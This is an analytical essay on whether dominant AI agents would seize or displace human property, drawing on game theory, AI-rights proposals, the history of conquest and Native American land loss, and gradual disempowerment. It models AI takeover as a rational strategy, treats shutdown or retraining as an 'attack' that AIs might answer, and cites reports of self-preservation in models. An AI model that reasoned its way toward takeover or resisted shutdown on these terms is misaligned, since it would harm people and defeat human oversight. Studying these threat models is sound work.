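Hanson argues that a well-integrated group would learn early about a plan to rob it, retaliate against whoever proposed the plan and suggest other victims. AI agents that worked for people could do this on their behalf, and would lose their own income if the plan succeeded. But the plotters might still win these agents over by offering them a share of the proceeds.

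Large differences in strength among AIs would also help protect people. In Jordan's pillage game, a weak party defends another because it expects to be the next victim, and weak AIs might defend people for the same reason. But if the strongest AIs could overpower all the others combined, the weak ones couldn't stop them.

People would have to make these arrangements early, while they could still influence how AI agents own property and which courts the agents use. The agents could still undo the arrangements later, for instance by setting up their own courts.

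### Salib and Goldstein's games

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that governments should let AI agents make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can, because otherwise people and AIs will probably fight. They model this danger as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently. For people, this includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them.

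| | People attack | People ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs ignore people | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, because it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

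A contract not to fight wouldn't solve the problem, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be switched off might not solve it either. Suppose people make the AIs work for them but grant them this right, so that the two sides in effect share the 5,000 that people could have won by attacking. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer this to rebelling, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer it to leaving the AIs alone, so 5,000 is enough for both. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides, even though the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

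Salib and Goldstein think ordinary contracts would work better, because trade increases the total payoff. People might give an AI some computing power in exchange for a new vaccine. Without courts, each side would do best to take what it was promised and deliver nothing. If courts punish cheating, both deliver, and each gains 3 a round. Attacking brings the attacker 5,000 but ends the trading. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking.

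### Does trade beat a one-off seizure?

That total counts gains in the distant future as much as gains today. With a discount factor of δ a round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), so it is worth at least as much as an attack if

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5,000

which means δ must be at least 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would, in general, simply mean that cooperation takes more rounds to win. That is right if δ is 0.9995, when it takes 3,583 rounds instead of 1,667. But if δ is 0.999, trade is worth only 3,000 even if it lasts forever.

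How much patience this requires depends on the length of a round. If the two sides trade every day, a δ of 0.9994 per round is only about 0.80 per year. If they trade once a year, they have to be extremely patient. The game also understates the payoff from peaceful trade, because two sides that trade in peace should presumably still get the 3,000 each that they would get by ignoring each other. Trade then has to add only 2,000, and δ has to be only 0.9985.

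Growth could make a bigger difference. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become astronomical, but every round in their game is worth the same. The table shows what happens if the first round is still worth 3 and later rounds are worth more, while the prize for attacking stays at 5,000.

| Gains from trade | Lowest δ at which trade matches an attack |
|---|---|
| Grow by 1% a round | 0.9895 |
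| Stay the same | 0.9994 |
| Shrink by 1% a round | None |

If the gains shrink by 1% a round, their total never exceeds 300, even without discounting. If the prize and the gains both grow by 1% a round, the threshold in the first row stays the same.

Salib and Goldstein recognise that the gains could run out. AIs might buy resources from people at first, but once they had what they wanted, people would need to offer useful labour. Like Noah Smith, they think people could still find such work if AIs were short of computer chips, which people don't need to live. But if AIs were short of energy, Salib and Goldstein think an AI would want to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

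They also treat the prize as a one-time gain, although land and power stations keep producing. Suppose the 5,000 is the value that an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 places on resources that yield 50 a round. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 values trade at 30,000 but those resources at 500,000. As with Thompson's taxes, patience doesn't protect people if the agent gains more each round by holding their resources itself than by trading.

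The appendix tests the argument with smaller numbers and also assumes no growth. Trade is worth 4 a round for three rounds, or 12 in total, while a one-sided attack brings a total of 10, so both sides cooperate. But the attacker's total is 10 no matter when it attacks, so an agent that trades for two rounds and then attacks loses the 8 it has already earned.

Vaccines and computing power wouldn't vanish after an attack. If the attacker kept its earlier gains, it would end up with 18 instead of 12, and both sides would attack in the third round. Expecting this, both would attack in the second round and, by the same reasoning, in the first. Salib and Goldstein note elsewhere that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. Without a known last round, the two sides can't reason backward this way, but they still have to be patient for cooperation to last.

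Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. Let V be the value of lasting trade and q the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is then the better choice when

qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

If V is 5,001, a side has to be about 99.9% confident that the other will trade. If V is 6,000, anything above 50% is enough, and if V is 10,000, anything above about 17%.

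In a 2024 draft of the article, Salib and Goldstein argued that both sides would probably settle on trade, because they would gain more from it and because people already honour contracts with companies, foreign states and non-citizens. They recommend granting AIs rights before they become dangerous, because people giving up the chance to exploit weak AIs would be a more convincing sign of peaceful intentions than a promise.

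Like Goldstein's paper on war, the draft covers only AIs of moderate power. A dominant group would face a different game, in which it would have little reason to attack out of fear but could get a payoff of nearly 5,000 by attacking, regardless of what people did. Within this game, only the value of continued trade would restrain it. Salib and Goldstein suggest raising the cost of an attack, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover. People could manage without those chips more easily than AIs could, though the group might disable the system first.

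Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging for groups that have to go on living side by side, but AI agents that dominate humans might not have to live alongside them.

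### Would rights make AIs harder to control?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, opposes AI rights in general. In a Guardian interview quoted in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights*, he called demands for them "a huge mistake". He said the most advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving AIs rights would eventually mean people weren't allowed to shut them down. The post replies that human rights law has always balanced competing rights, without requiring one group to give up all its rights for another group.

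Salib and Goldstein's proposal is more limited than the one Bengio seems to have in mind. They think rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy would probably make people less safe. They also expect people to override AI rights if AIs did something terrible, such as attempting a takeover. But dominant AIs could stop people from doing this. Weaker AIs might trust their rights less if they knew people could withdraw them, and peace in the trading game depends on that trust.

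### Does owning capital protect people?

Barnett compares people living on capital and welfare to Qatari citizens and to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost most of their power as a class, but many prospered because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense and they could invest in industry.

One reader replied that other people had overtaken the aristocrats by earning wages, and that AI workers probably couldn't do the same. Without special laws or strong social norms, AI workers would be unlikely to earn more than it cost to run them, so people would keep most of the wealth. That would be good for people's income, but it would also make h very large, so fear of the precedent would do little to stop AI agents from robbing them. That fear would deter agents more if they had become rich within the law, because they would have more of their own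 property to lose.

The rights Salib and Goldstein propose would let AI agents become rich in this way. In later work, summarised in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they argue that the economy would also grow faster, because AIs that could keep their earnings would work harder, innovate more and choose more valuable work. They cite an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's output by nearly 18%. Whether AIs would respond to ownership as serfs did depends on how much they want things for themselves.

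They accept that AIs might end up consuming half of all resources, but argue that people would still gain once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If growth rose from 3% to 5% a year, the economy would reach that point in about 36 years. They would deal with inequality by taxing large fortunes, whether people or AIs held them, and redistributing the money.

A dominant group would have less reason to accept such taxes than to respect people's property. Its members might protect that property to keep their own safe, but the taxes would take some of what they own.

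## Has conquest paid, and when did stronger peoples trade instead?

Modellers can make either trade or conquest more profitable by choosing suitable numbers, so optimists and pessimists also appeal to history. Optimists note that rich countries today seldom fight for territory and prosper by trading. Pessimists point to the Americas, where Europeans could have bought large areas with cheap manufactured goods but often took the land instead.

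### What occupiers got from industrial countries

The best-known argument that conquest is no longer profitable comes from the British writer Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that a modern country can't enrich itself by seizing territory, trade or tribute, because wealth now rests on credit and contracts that cross borders. If an invading army emptied London's banks, merchants in the invader's own country who had lent to London firms would lose their money, and their own banks might fail. Angell thought war was still possible, but that the winner would gain nothing from it. In the chapter *Foreign Trade and Military Power*, he added that Swiss and Belgian merchants were taking business from British ones while British battleships guarded against Germany.

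Even readers who agreed with Angell thought he had overstated his case. Jones (1915) replied in *The Economics of War and Conquest* that a conqueror can gain economically, but can expect to gain considerably less than the war costs. A reviewer in The Spectator (1933) found many overstatements in the early edition but thought the main argument still held. The reviewer quoted Angell's claim that trade depends on natural wealth and a population able to work it, so an invader can't utterly destroy a country's trade without destroying its people. Angell assumed that no invader out for profit would do that. AI agents that could work the natural wealth themselves would have less reason to spare the population.

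The political scientist Peter Liberman challenged Angell's view in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), which studied five cases of occupation: Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg during the First World War, the Allies in the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, Japan's empire, Nazi Germany in western Europe, and the Soviet Union in eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies because they can crush opposition and force people to collaborate. Conquest paid poorly in Belgium and in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, which he blamed on occupiers who weren't ruthless enough. He also thought that modernisation makes conquest more profitable, since a richer country has more to plunder.

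Liberman asked whether conquest pays, leaving out the losses and expense of winning the war and any retaliation by other states. He accepted that it usually doesn't pay once these are included. But a dominant group might win easily and have no strong rivals, so his narrower question is the relevant one for it.

The occupiers still needed local workers. Klemann and Kudryashov's *Occupied Economies* describes how Nazi Germany had to choose between plundering the countries it held, like Olson's roving bandit, and keeping their economies running to supply its war, like his stationary bandit. Its choice varied by country and changed during the war.

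Stephen Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that the evidence shows as much as Liberman claims. He points out that Liberman looked only at countries that an invader had managed to hold. Countries that resist fiercely, as Vietnam and Afghanistan did, seldom get into such a sample, and they would also be the hardest to exploit. Brooks also thinks the Soviet empire lost money. He cites an estimate that it cost the Soviet Union up to 3% of its national product in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of that going to eastern Europe. A 1988 report still put the subsidy to the eastern European allies at $17 billion a year.

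Brooks gives four reasons why conquering the most advanced countries has become less profitable since the Second World War. Companies spread their production over many countries, depend more on alliances with other companies, and can invest abroad more easily. The most advanced economies also depend more on knowledge. A conqueror who seizes one country may therefore get parts of many production lines but no complete one, while investors put their money elsewhere and skilled workers keep what they know to themselves. Brooks thinks that none of these changes is decisive alone but that together they matter a great deal. He deduces this rather than measuring what a recent conqueror obtained.

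AI agents that seized one country might have this problem with computer chips, because the chip factories and the makers of their machines are spread across several countries. That would protect people until the agents controlled the whole supply chain or could build their own. Angell's and Brooks's arguments don't apply to sunlight, ore or bare land.

### When settlers bought land and when they took it

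European settlers in North America mostly wanted land rather than workers, so their dealings with Native Americans are a closer parallel. The young United States often bought the land, and by 1790 its government had concluded that buying was cheaper than seizing it, since Native nations had formidable fighters and could side with a European power. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war to please a few intruders on Native land would cost other Americans a thousand times the value of their settlements.

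*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) builds an economic model on this sort of calculation. As The American Conservative explains, the model predicts more violence when fighting gets easier, for instance when one side has better weapons. It predicts more bargaining when negotiating gets easier, for instance when other tribes recognise a tribe's claim to its land.

Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, put the model into equations. Each side's surplus from trade is

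surplus = cost of fighting − gain from fighting − cost of trading

and a trade can happen if the two surpluses add up to more than zero. If land simply passes from one side to the other, one side's gain from fighting is the other's loss, so the gains cancel out. A sale is then possible whenever fighting would cost the two sides more in total than negotiating. This is Fearon's settlement range with the cost of negotiating taken off.

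Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of land is worth 100 to both a group of settlers and a tribe. Negotiating a sale costs each side 5. A war would cost the settlers 50 and the tribe 40, and the settlers would have a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 10 to the settlers and nothing to the tribe. So the settlers would pay up to 85 for the land rather than fight, and the tribe would accept as little as 5.

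| | Most the settlers will pay | Least the tribe will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers pay for their own war | 85 | 5 |
| Taxpayers elsewhere cover 45 of the settlers' 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Settlers have a 90% chance of winning, at a cost of 5 | 10 | −25 |
| The same, but negotiating costs each side 25 | −10 | −5 |

A negative price means the tribe gives up the land and something else as well. As fighting costs the settlers less, the highest price they will pay falls from 85 to 10, but a sale is still possible. The last row is the only one with no price that both sides prefer to war, because negotiating would cost the two sides 50 in total and fighting only 45. So in this version of the model, a lower cost of fighting leads first to lower land prices, and to war only if negotiating is also costly.

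Bargaining probably got harder as settlers moved west. Anderson and McChesney thought some western tribes had less clearly defined property rights, so a buyer couldn't be sure who was entitled to sell. Each treaty the United States broke also gave the next tribe less reason to sign one.

### Treaties and battles

Anderson and McChesney tested their model by comparing the numbers of treaties and battles. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years, and after the Civil War battles rose sharply while treaties stopped.

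They attribute this to the standing army that the United States acquired during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Afterwards they could lobby Washington to send soldiers at other people's expense, as in the second row of the table. Officers also wanted battles, which brought them promotion and glory.

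According to Wooster's *Military-Indian Conflict*, by the end of the century the army had fought more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes with Native Americans and lost more than 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing, about three per engagement. The Hoover Institution notes that just 5,000 soldiers patrolled a million square miles where 200,000 to 300,000 Native Americans lived. Conquering them was hard and slow, but it took a small share of the country's resources.

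The count of treaties and battles fits the model, but it is a weaker test than it looks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the article, dates the shift towards warfare to about 1830. If that is right, an army created in the 1840s can't have started it. Congress also ended treaty-making with Native nations in 1871, after which the government took land by statute and presidential order, so treaties would have stopped then even if fighting had become no cheaper.

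Making settlers pay for their own wars may have discouraged long campaigns, but it didn't stop local volunteers from committing atrocities. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010) cites the Sand Creek massacre of 1864, in which Colorado cavalrymen who had enlisted for 100 days attacked a peaceful Cheyenne camp. An army court of inquiry later condemned it as "cowardly and cold-blooded slaughter".

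### Buying under threat

The biggest problem with the count of treaties and battles is that it treats every treaty as a peaceful trade, including the 1835 Treaty of New Echota. A group of Cherokee who were willing to move west signed that treaty. The Cherokee Nation called it invalid, but the army marched the Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma anyway, on the Trail of Tears.

Military strength affected the price of land even when nobody fought. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, examined treaty terms and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for Native land. This fits the third row of the table.

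*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models bargaining between settlers and a Native group. The settlers first choose how much violence to use, which includes threats and settling in ways that spread disease and drive away game. The Native group then chooses how much to resist. Next, the settlers offer a payment, and if the Native group refuses it, the two sides go to war. In the model, settlers use violence because it reduces what they have to pay later. The settlers' government was also the only lawful buyer, so Native groups couldn't sell to a higher bidder.

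In this model, a Native group that depends more on settler goods is more likely to reach a deal, because the payment is worth more to it. Settlers use more violence before making an offer to a group with stronger ties to its land. When activists make resistance easier, settlers use less violence and pay more. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo illustrate these results with historical examples but don't estimate how large the effects were.

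Even a treaty that both sides signed could leave the sellers with nothing. In 1851, more than 100 Native nations in California agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost their land without compensation. A Californian senator explained that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that the whole army couldn't keep miners out once it was profitable to dig there. This was a commitment problem, because the government could not guarantee that its own citizens would keep the bargain.

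### Secure property for settlers

Settlers who ignored Native property rights carefully protected their own. They surveyed land, registered titles and took their disputes to court. Where they arrived before the surveyors, they formed clubs with written constitutions to record claims and settle quarrels. In 1840, when the government had been removing Native nations from their land for years, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville thought that love of property was stronger in the United States than anywhere else.

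The law also helped settlers at the boundary. An 1807 statute let the army evict squatters from Native and federal land, but the army rarely did. Squatters became numerous enough to matter in elections, and in 1841 Congress gave them a permanent right to buy 160 acres at the minimum price before anyone else could bid.

*Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) shows how a court can protect one group's land titles by weakening another's. Johnson claimed land in Illinois that Native nations had sold in the 1770s, while M'Intosh had bought his from the federal government in 1818. The Supreme Court ruled for M'Intosh, holding that Native nations could occupy and use their land but couldn't sell it to whomever they pleased.

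This weakens the hope that AI agents would respect people's titles because their own property originally came from people. The Supreme Court faced a similar difficulty and avoided it by recognising only purchases made through the government. Johnson's side lost, but the ruling made most settlers' titles more secure.

### How much land did they lose?

Farrell, Burow and colleagues made the most systematic estimate in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021). They used treaties, court records, federal archives and tribes' own publications to map where each tribe in the contiguous United States once lived, then compared those areas with the land that federal or state governments recognise as tribal today.

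| | Historical period | Present day |
|---|---|---|
| Area with at least one tribe | 7.01 million km² | 0.43 million km² |
| Tribes with recognised land | All in the dataset | About 58% |
| Average size of those tribes' land | 100% | 2.6% |

The total area of tribes' land fell by 93.9%, or by 98.9% if land that several tribes shared is counted once for each tribe. Tribes' present lands are on average 239 kilometres from their historical ones. Their present lands get about 23% less rain and are 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas, but they are also lower and less rugged, which may make them easier to farm.

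Farrell and colleagues count a whole county as historical land if a tribe had territory in any part of it, but they measure present-day land much more precisely, which exaggerates the loss. The records also omit some historical land, which understates the loss. Neither problem seems likely to change the conclusion that tribes lost nearly all their land.

The United States had paid about $800 million for Native land by the twentieth century, or roughly 50 cents for each acre lost, based on the area in the table. From 1820, settlers buying land from the government paid at least $1.25 an acre. Some of the difference is due to the expense of surveying and the long wait for buyers, but much of it is probably due to the Native sellers' weak position.

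### Where trade lasted

Settlers and Native Americans sometimes traded peacefully for generations. The Acadians, who were French colonists, settled among the Native Mi'kmaq people around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now eastern Canada. According to Cosh, in *When Acadians and Mik'maq coexisted in a state of peaceful anarchy*, the Mi'kmaq trapped animals and traded the fur for food and European technology. The two peoples also intermarried. Candela and Geloso report that historians find no violence between the two peoples for more than a century, and they estimate that the Acadians were richer than the French colonists in Quebec.

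Candela and Geloso think peace lasted because neither people had a strong state, so anyone who wanted a war would have had to pay for it themselves. Muskets were expensive, costing between one and four months' income per person in early eighteenth-century Quebec, and Native Americans could buy them too. Both peoples also made decisions by consensus, which made it hard for a few land-hungry families to draw everyone else into a war.

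In Quebec, by contrast, the French crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665, when the colony had 3,215 inhabitants, and they went to war against the Mohawks. Taxpayers in France bore much of the cost, while the colonists got the benefit.

The peace around the Bay of Fundy ended in 1755, when Britain, which could pay for soldiers from elsewhere, used its army and navy to deport most of the Acadians. The Acadians and their trading partners had not turned on each other.

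This is good evidence that people who pay for their own wars fight less, but weaker evidence about how a dominant group would behave, because the Acadians were never clearly dominant. They also created much of their farmland by draining tidal marshes, so they needed less of the land the Mi'kmaq were using.

The fur trade further north is a better test, since it involved a powerful company. The Hudson's Bay Company, which the English crown chartered in 1670, bought furs from Native trappers for two centuries. It had little to gain from driving them away, because it relied on them to find and trap the animals. Settling the land would have ruined the business. In 1870, the company's territory passed to Canada, which wanted the prairies for farms and a railway. Candela and Geloso note that relations between settlers and Native people in Canada worsened only slowly until the country was founded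 in 1867, and rapidly after that.

Europeans therefore kept trading longest where they wanted something Native people produced, and took most where they wanted the land itself. Fur traders relied on Native trappers, much as the caravans Leeson describes relied on African villagers, who left rubber in the forest until a caravan had paid for it. Driving the trappers away would have reduced a trader's supply of furs, but it would have given a farmer land to cultivate.

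### Would AI agents behave like the settlers?

In the American case, force became easier for the stronger side to use, and that side came to value land more than the goods the land's owners could sell. Both changes would probably also occur with a dominant group of AI agents, and they could happen much faster. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, about thirteenfold in 90 years. AI agents could multiply that much as soon as they had enough chips and electricity, and their demand for land could grow with their numbers.

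Weaker peoples could also fare better when they had rival buyers. While Britain, France and Spain competed for North America, Native nations could play one against another, and their bargaining position weakened as those rivals left. People might likewise get better terms from several competing groups of AI agents than from one dominant group.

European germs killed enormous numbers of Native Americans and weakened nations that might otherwise have held their land. AI agents carry no infections, so they would face a human population at full strength unless they released a disease on purpose.

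Conflict over land was worse because settlers had the same biology as the people already living there, and so needed the same fertile soil and fresh water. AI agents would have little reason to compete for farmland until they ran short of empty land.

Shared biology also allowed Acadians and Mi'kmaq to marry and have children, who had relatives on both sides. Grace hopes trade and friendship will blur the line between people and AIs, but people and AIs can't have children who belong to both groups.

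Native Americans also had sympathisers among the settlers. Silas Soule, an officer at Sand Creek, ordered his company not to fire and later testified against his commander. He was then shot dead in Denver. Some AI agents might also object to dispossessing people, but their protests would help only if the other agents had some reason to listen.

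## Could people lose what they need without anyone meaning to take it?

The settlers generally knew whose land they were taking. Other species have mostly lost their land to people who gave them no thought, and AI agents might treat people the same way. The agents could respect every property right, want nothing that people own, and still leave people without affordable food or a livable climate.

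One way to tell displacement from expropriation is to ask whether the harm would still happen if the victims had nothing worth taking. A thief has no reason to break into an empty house, but power stations would warm a river just as much if nobody downstream owned anything valuable.

| | Expropriation | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The group wants what people hold and chooses to take it | The group wants something else, and people's loss plays no part in the decision |
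| How people lose | Force, or the threat of it | Physical side effects, higher prices or new rules |
| What can prevent it | Resistance, punishment, or income the group would lose | Charges for damage, liability, or concern for people |

Clearing land falls somewhere between expropriation and displacement. A farmer who cuts down a forest wants the land the animals live on, but he doesn't recognise any claim they have to it. Agents that covered farmland with solar panels would be expropriating people if they knew the land was someone's and took it anyway, and displacing them if they thought it was vacant. People would go equally hungry in both cases, but only agents that recognise an owner would consider how the owner might react.

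### Heat and pollution

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which spreads beyond the property of whoever runs them. Suppose a group uses 18 terawatts, as much as today's world economy, and gets it from nuclear reactors or satellites, so that its heat adds to what Earth already absorbs from the sun. Averaged over the planet's surface, this is a negligible 0.035 watts per square metre. If the group doubles its energy use every year, the figure reaches 4.5 watts after seven years. That is slightly more than the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and would eventually warm the planet by roughly 3°C. After ten years it reaches 36 watts, enough for about 9°C of warming even before melting ice and other feedbacks add to it.

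Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land. The group could avoid both problems by moving its industry into space. Chips need cooling, so the group would have its own reason to limit the heat, but chips can work in air that is too hot for wheat.

Even people who would welcome AI agents gaining power lawfully worry that AIs could take what humans need without meaning to. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a future in which people peacefully lose most of their relative wealth and influence, but it doesn't count a future as peaceful if AIs heat the atmosphere until everyone dies.

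People already harm one another on a large scale as a side effect of what they do. Mongabay's *New report warns of mounting planetary crises and pathways to hope* (2025) covers a United Nations assessment by 287 scientists, which found that pollution contributes to about 9 million premature deaths a year. The polluters gain nothing from those deaths, and many polluters are subject to laws meant to protect the victims.

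### What people did to other species

A million species face extinction if current trends continue, according to a 2019 assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on nature. The Ecologist's article on the assessment, *A million species threatened*, reports that human activity has driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since the sixteenth century.

Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, compared the causes as part of that IPBES assessment. They screened more than 45,000 studies and used 163 that compared at least two causes in the same setting. They ranked the causes by how often each did more damage than another, but did not estimate each cause's share of the losses.

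Changes in land and sea use ranked first, mainly because people expanded and intensified farming. Direct exploitation, such as hunting, fishing and logging, ranked second, and pollution third. The gap between the first two wasn't statistically significant worldwide, but it was on land. In the sea, exploitation ranked first and climate change second.

Direct exploitation is the closest of these to deliberate taking, because people want the animal or tree itself. The ranking suggests that people do the most damage by taking when they want the living things, as with fish, and by displacing them when they want the space. A dominant group that wanted sunlight and land would resemble farmers, who do damage mainly by displacement.

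Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the ranking, and Jaureguiberry and colleagues had far more evidence about vertebrates than about plants or insects. The parallel with people is also imperfect, because animals, unlike people, can't object to a proposed development. But the evidence shows that a dominant party can cause enormous losses without wanting them. CIEEM's *IPBES-12*, a summary of a newer IPBES assessment, reports that human-made capital per person has roughly doubled since 1992, while stocks of natural capital have fallen by about 40%.

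### Outbid for land and energy

People could also lose access to land through legal buying and selling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy produces more overall.

Suppose a fixed area of land is for rent, people spend H on it and AI agents spend A. People then get a share of

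H / (H + A)

If people spend 30 and the agents spend 70, people get 30% of the land. If people later spend 60 and the agents 540, people get 10%, even though they are paying twice as much. If people need 20% of the land to feed themselves, they run short once the agents spend more than four times as much as they do.

Landowners gain when agents bid up the price of land, because they can sell or let at the higher price. Tenants and anyone who buys food lose, though no one making a sale intends to harm them. Economists call harm that reaches people only through prices a *pecuniary externality*. A tax like those on pollution wouldn't fix it, because the agents already pay the full price of the land. People would need more income, or land that the agents weren't allowed to bid for.

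Someone asked Barnett what would happen if AIs lawfully bought up farmland for other uses and many people could no longer provide for themselves. He agreed that this would be bad but thought it unlikely. He expects automation to create so much wealth that people will easily be able to live on welfare, charity, help from relatives, investments, or jobs for which customers prefer a human.

His answer is strongest if energy gets cheap. Growing a person's food under lamps takes about 10 kilowatts, or 240 kilowatt-hours a day. That costs $24 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and $2.40 at 1 cent. Food grown this way therefore limits how much scarce farmland can raise food prices. But the agents would also bid for the electricity, and the economy's total wealth helps people only if enough of it reaches them.

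### Rules for the most productive users

A government might also change the rules to favour whoever produces the most. Suppose a river can either irrigate farms that pay 10 million in tax or cool data centres that pay 200 million. An official who reassigns the water may only be trying to fund hospitals. If the government makes the same choice about roads, building permits and air pollution limits, people can lose the conditions they depend on without anyone deciding to harm them.

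Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must already meet minimum wages, safety standards and payroll contributions when they hire people, but face few equivalent requirements when they use AI systems. They expect AI profits to provide a growing share of tax revenue, which would make governments less dependent on citizens. Their closest existing example is the *rentier state*, which relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people, and so has less reason to answer to them. They also fear that AI systems will draft and interpret laws too complex for people to understand.

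This weakens Hanson's hope that sharing a legal system with AIs would keep people safe. The agents could keep obeying the same laws as people while those laws changed through a series of amendments that each looked reasonable.

### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* combines these pressures into a larger argument. Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI that can replace people in those roles ends that dependence. It also makes deliberate steering harder, because people have less money and can no longer apply pressure by refusing to work.

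Some researchers think that if people lost influence over one system, such as the economy, they would lose it over others, such as the state. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying, as tobacco companies did. If the state supports the people who lost their jobs, they then depend on it. All of this could happen without AI agents plotting together or disobeying their instructions.

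They distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people live comfortably but no longer decide much, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. The first is much easier to believe on present evidence, since the second also requires both the market and the state to fail people.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, agrees that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit disappears once AI makes human labour unnecessary.

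Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people who expect to lose their livelihoods normally organise and fight back. Expectations alone can change events. For example, a bank can fail because customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Fear of advanced AI might likewise set off a political upheaval before the AI arrives.

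The disagreement is largely about how strong that opposition would be, which a rough model can illustrate. Let h be people's influence, from 0 to 1. Suppose competition erodes it by 5% a year, and people win some back at a rate that depends both on how much they have lost and on how much they have left to fight with:

yearly change in h = −0.05h + k·h(1 − h)

The constant k measures how hard people push back. If k is 0.1, the decline stops when people still have half their influence, but if k is 0.05 or less, their influence keeps falling towards zero.

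Jedlička in effect says that the gradual scenarios leave out k. That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and resist, and give reasons to think resistance would weaken. They argue that companies would use their wealth to shape public opinion, and that automated police could stop protests before they grew. But they don't show that k would be too small, and history gives plenty of reason to expect a fight. Fighting would help people most if they did it early, since they would probably lose to a group that was already dominant.

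### Why people don't pay ants

If people and AI agents can talk, people might bargain their way out of some kinds of displacement. Grace draws this lesson from ants, which people poison in their kitchens partly because they can't ask them to leave. If people could offer the ants honey in the garden in exchange for staying out of the kitchen, both might be better off.

She also thinks ants could do paid work. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, so she guesses $5 would be enough to hire it. She estimates from how fast meat ants strip a carcass that a colony could carry away 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Ants would have a bigger advantage inside pipes or on the outside of a skyscraper.

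In her view, people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate, whereas people and AI agents can. She concedes that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, whereas ants can do things people can't. People would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people.

One commenter's reply resembles Soares's argument about better trading partners. If a small robot could clean the cafeteria for $2 a day, the ants would lose the job no matter how well they negotiated. The replacement could also be a new breed of ant that ate less and accepted lower pay.

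Others doubted that being able to talk is worth much in itself. People communicate quite well with dogs, and some animals understand exchange, but people own these animals and breed them to be obedient. A trainer can make a fortune from a film dog's work while rewarding the dog with biscuits.

These objections are strong against the idea that AI agents would hire people, but weaker against the kitchen bargain, because moving out of the way takes no skill. Its value to the stronger party is the time, damage and poison it saves. An AI group could warn people before it flooded a valley and pay them to leave, as long as they had somewhere else to go. But if it could remove them by force with almost no effort or damage, it would have little reason to offer more than the warning.

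### Would people feed mosquitoes or kill them?

Barnett makes a similar argument about mosquitoes. He says that if people could make a deal with mosquitoes, people would offer them stored blood in return for an end to bites. Mosquitoes would get a reliable meal, and people would be rid of several tropical diseases. He argues that no such deal exists because mosquitoes can't make agreements, not because of the difference in power.

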